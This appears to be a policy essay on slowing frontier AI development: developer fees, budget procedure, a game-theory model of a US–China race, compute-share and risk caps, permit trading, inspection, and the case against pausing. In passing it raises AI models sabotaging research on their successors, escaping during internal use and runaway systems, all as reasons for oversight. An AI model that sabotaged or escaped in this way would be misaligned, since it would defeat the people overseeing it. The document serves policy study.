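Illinois and New York charge each large developer a share of the cost of running their laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge. Faivre and Cen point to a federal precedent, the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration.

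A state office of 40 people would cost $20 million if each person cost $500,000, including equipment and computing power. If ten developers split this equally, each would pay $2 million, at most 0.4 per cent of a large developer's revenue. The charge itself would hardly change what the developers train, but the staff it funds might change it.

A charge that only covers costs also avoids the conflict of interest that a large AI tax or a public shareholding would create. The state's income from the charge would not rise if AI sales doubled, so its treasury would have no reason to oppose a pause. Developers cannot withhold the money when they dislike a decision, whereas a private auditor's customer could stop paying.

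Federal oversight still depends mainly on what Congress decides to spend each year. For 2026, Congress set aside at most $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A 0.1 per cent charge on $150 billion of AI sales would raise $150 million, 15 times as much, which would pay for 300 inspectors at $500,000 each. Congress would have to reserve the money for them, because tax revenue otherwise goes into the general budget.

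Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote. This charge could pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and some kinds of spending.

The same procedure limits what else the bill can do. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can have a provision removed if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. A tax on training runs and money for inspectors could stay in the bill, but a requirement to let the inspectors in, or a power to stop a model, probably could not. Congress might therefore fund 300 inspectors without giving them the right to enter a laboratory.

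Congress might get around this by taxing developers less if they accept inspection. If the tax were 3 per cent of AI revenue without inspection and 1 per cent with it, a company with $70 billion in AI revenue would save $1.4 billion a year by accepting. The difference in rates would clearly affect the budget, but it might not survive a challenge under the Byrd rule. Most companies would probably accept inspection, but one with something serious to hide could pay the higher rate to avoid it. Congress would therefore still need an ordinary law, with 60 Senate votes, to make inspection compulsory.

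## Agreements to slow development

EU and American state laws can slow the developers they cover, but a government that holds back its own companies may let a rival country take the lead. Companies also fear falling behind their rivals. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, its competitors were free to carry on. That year, researchers, laboratory employees and the heads of AI companies proposed that everyone slow down together.

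### Why each side keeps going

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan describes the AI race as a game between two countries. Each can either pause its most advanced AI research or advance. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over advanced AI another 4. The two share control equally if they make the same choice, and a country that advances alone takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

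If both countries pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a payoff of 3. Its expected payoff is therefore 2.7, or 2.5 after subtracting the cost of 0.2. The table shows one country's payoff in each case, and the other country's payoffs are the same.

| | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The choice between pausing and advancing AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI systems. Each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, so both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get from a joint pause.

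The numbers are invented, and whether the countries race depends on how much leaders value control. If control were worth 1 instead of 4, each country would do better to pause, regardless of what the other did.

### What a common tax would need

If governments tax any developer that advances, and the developers in each country face the payoffs in the table, the result depends on the tax rate and on how many countries charge it.

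| Tax on advancing | Only one country charges it | Both countries charge it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Both advance | Both advance |
| 0.5 | Taxed country pauses, other advances | One pauses, other advances |
| 0.8 | Taxed country pauses, other advances | Both pause |

At best, a tax in one country can stop only that country's developers. In Gan's figures, this would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 20 per cent. But the country with the tax would get 0.6 instead of 1.0 and its rival would get 3.2, so the taxing government would be under pressure to repeal the tax.

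A common tax would have to exceed 0.7, the gain from advancing while the other side pauses. The tax would fail if either government secretly refunded it, because a subsidy of 0.8 would cancel a tax of 0.8. It would also fail if a government built the system itself, because that government would be paying the tax to itself. Each country would therefore need to inspect the other's AI development as well as its tax receipts. If inspectors can do that, agreeing on a limit to development is simpler than agreeing on a tax.

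### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

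Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He was worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that a more capable system might repeat the Hugging Face attack with far worse results. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He proposed three steps:

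- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepts that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

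Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from the public would not prevent it from escaping during internal use. The evaluators could make later limits enforceable, but they do not slow development by themselves.

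In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, which is a good reason to let someone else set the limits.

In November, Amodei addressed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents five elements as the minimum for an effective law and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race.

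On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, have independent auditors assess their controls, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

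Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack, but does not limit what either country builds.

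### Limits on computing power, research models and risk

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed plan for such limits, which would start in the United States and extend to other countries later. The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. For a longer slowdown, the project suggests three kinds of limit.

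The first proposal would require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The company could not get around this limit by training on its customers' data or buying data generated by other companies' AI.

Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, so the company would have to publish its safety results and nearly all of the code. If it used the computing power set aside for safety to improve its models instead, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would share the benefit. The project would start by setting aside about 5 per cent and raise that share once the rules worked.

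The pace of progress would fall proportionally less than research's share of computing power. In Gan's models, the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing power it uses, so cutting research from 50 to 5 per cent of the total would reduce the pace, at a given date and level of capability, to about a third rather than a tenth. The AI Futures Project also assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent of computing power for research. This would raise the effective share to 10 per cent and the pace to about 45 per cent of full speed.

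Another option is to bar companies from automating their AI research with models that finished training less than nine months earlier. A new model could then not immediately help build its successor or sabotage that work. The rule has the most effect if AI speeds up research a lot, so people who doubt that it will lose little by accepting it.

The project's preferred option is to cap each company's risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month. Several outside assessors with access to the company would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Like a tax on estimated risk, the cap would reward a company for making its system safer, whereas the other limits apply to careful and careless companies alike.

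A ceiling of 1 per cent is still very high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk would together reach a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in 17 months. The project gives 40 per cent as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

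The ceiling also gives officials more opportunity for abuse, since they could pressure an assessor to punish a company they disliked. The AI Futures Project considers compute shares safer in this respect because cheating is easier to prove.

The project also prefers the ceiling because it slows companies most in the last stage, when the systems are most dangerous. Gan finds a problem with this if only one country has a ceiling and its rival keeps racing. In the main example, a ceiling or a delay on research models lowers the risk from the leading country but raises the total risk, because the rival can catch up just when both have very capable systems. Compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The best domestic rule may therefore depend on whether other countries join.

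### Could companies trade their limits?

A government can lower the cost of a limit on computing power by letting companies trade their allowances. Suppose two companies may each use 10 units for research. One more unit is worth $5 billion to the first company, and the second would lose $2 billion by giving one up. If the second sells the first a unit for $3 billion, both gain and the total stays at 20.

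Tradable permits work for greenhouse gases because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. In AI, if ten companies each had permits for 10 units of computing power, nine might sell theirs to the tenth, which could then train a model with 100 units. The total would not change, but the most capable model would be far more dangerous. A government could allow trade in computing power only if it also capped the size of each training run.

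In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, countries let computing power double only once a year, companies trade permits within that limit, and the proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens. The dividend matters because only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

Selling a fixed number of permits limits AI development and raises revenue, and may give the government less of a conflict of interest than a stake in AI profits would. If a government sells 100 permits at $5 billion each, it raises $500 billion. If it sells only 80 and scarcity drives the price to $8 billion, it raises $640 billion. A stricter limit could therefore increase revenue, though a complete pause would leave no permits to sell. But a high price also gives companies a reason to hide computing power.

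Companies could also trade permits under a risk ceiling. A company that cut its risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent a month could sell the unused half percentage point, which would reward it for being careful. But if assessors saw only half of the buyer's true risk, the buyer could add a full point, and total risk would rise by half a point. The companies whose risk was most underestimated would tend to buy the permits, because they would get the most out of each one.

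Rival countries are less likely to trade permits, because a country that sold its permits would give up part of its share of control, which in Gan's game is worth more than everything else.

### Who should give up computing power for safety

Any rule that reserves computing power for safety takes it from customers or from capability research. Gan models this choice for one laboratory, from when AI can do machine learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that people lose control. The laboratory uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety.

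Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The regulator may reduce the services customers would have received over the 18 months by at most 11.5 per cent, and may not delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months. The table shows the best results Gan found when customers supply all the extra computing power.

| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
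|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| About 15% throughout | 58% |
| About 26% early on, then 5% | 52% |
| Set separately for twelve stages | 51% |

Most of the improvement over a constant share comes from doing the safety work early, because early knowledge makes every later stage safer. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14 per cent. Cutting capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point in both cases.

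Slowing research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research will eventually free. Gan finds that the extra computing power should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of the total once research has finished, but from research if research takes up more than about 64 per cent to begin with. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. On that figure the extra computing power should come from research, although the 73 per cent includes free users.

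Gan's model is more useful for deciding when to do safety research than for predicting how many disasters that research would prevent. Gan takes the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's example and assumes that a year's pause at the start would cut it to 40 per cent, so the model already assumes that safety research works well. It also assumes that the danger ends when the laboratory reaches the last stage. If the danger continues, a constant rule with the same budget leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

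### What inspectors would have to see

A laboratory's own records may not be good enough to enforce these shares. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety, but Gan notes that the figure comes from best-effort labels over a single week. An agreement between governments that distrust each other would need much better evidence.

| What to observe | How | How certain today |
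|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track them from the factory | Promising for new chips, since few companies make them |
| Data centres | Visit sites and check their electricity use | Good for large sites, weaker for small or hidden ones |
| Training runs | Place auditors inside or monitor network traffic | Possible with a company's help, unproven against a hostile state |
| New algorithms | Interview staff and require publication | Poor |

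The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies are enough for domestic rules and the United States could begin almost immediately. For an international agreement, it wants devices that monitor the connections between chips, because a state could tamper with its own equipment or build secret data centres. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), developing the technology would take one to two years, and inspectors would then track 98.5 per cent of chips.

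The remaining 1.5 per cent might not stay harmless. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) points out that untracked computing power can do more as algorithms improve, and that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a task every year, after five years the hidden 1.5 per cent could do what 48 per cent of the total could do at the start.

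### Why an agreement may run out of time

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If both pause and the follower secretly continues, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. But both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster.

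| Start of the secret programme | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| When the pause begins | 12 months |
| One year later | 8.6 months |
| Two years later | 5.7 months |

An inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would be adequate at first and too slow after a year.

At the start, a 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating. A country that cheats then has a 32 per cent chance of falling back to 1.0 and a 68 per cent chance of getting 3.2, for an average of 2.5, the same as if it had kept the agreement. This monitoring costs each country about 0.9 of the 1.5 it gains from the pause. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and the cost rises. After about 19 months it exceeds the gain, so the agreement is no longer worth joining on those terms.

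The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would fail from the start if it cost twice as much. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, but computing power there is limited to one doubling a year, whereas Gan assumes it doubles every six months. Slower growth would give the countries more time, so an agreement should restrict the supply of chips as well as their use.

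In Gan's model, a joint two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the danger ends once the first country completes its system safely. If the second country goes on to complete its own system with poorer safeguards, the pause lowers the chance only to 79 per cent. The two countries would therefore have to agree on how to resume development as well as when to pause it.

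### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will not wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A domestic slowdown can therefore provide about a year of extra time. The project replies that Chinese companies learn much from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. American laboratories are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. These are good arguments for a short slowdown, but not for a long one that China refuses to join.

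Slowing AI development also delays cures that would save lives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As an extreme case, suppose safe AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A two-year delay would then lead to 120 million deaths, or 1.5 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. A ten-year delay, as in *AI 2040*, would have to cut it by more than 7.5 points. Real cures would arrive more slowly, which lowers these thresholds, but a pause still becomes harder to justify with each year that adds little safety.

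Carlsmith supports restraint and takes the danger of concentrated power seriously. An agreement that only stops development is fairly simple, but one that lets safety research continue and approves new systems needs an institution to decide who may proceed. This could centralise AI development, and governments might have to share secret algorithms with rivals. He also worries that badly designed restraint could benefit authoritarian states. These problems are a reason to write narrow rules that apply equally to everyone, though such rules would treat safe and dangerous projects the same.

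Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that more safety does not have to mean slower progress. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the government's ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This is sensible when it is uncertain how near the danger is, since a government that slows AI too early delays its benefits for nothing.

Carlsmith agrees on the value of preparation, which he calls "building the brakes". He adds that people who admit survival might require a slowdown but still rule one out have in effect decided that in those cases "our plan is to die". The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether aggressive limits would help today, but all support trying moderate ones now.

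The disagreement is then about how long governments can wait. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will take over software engineering, and the technology for verifying an international agreement does not yet exist. If governments wait for clear proof of danger before developing it, they may have to rely on cruder measures. The project suggests that each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, which would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that depend on them.
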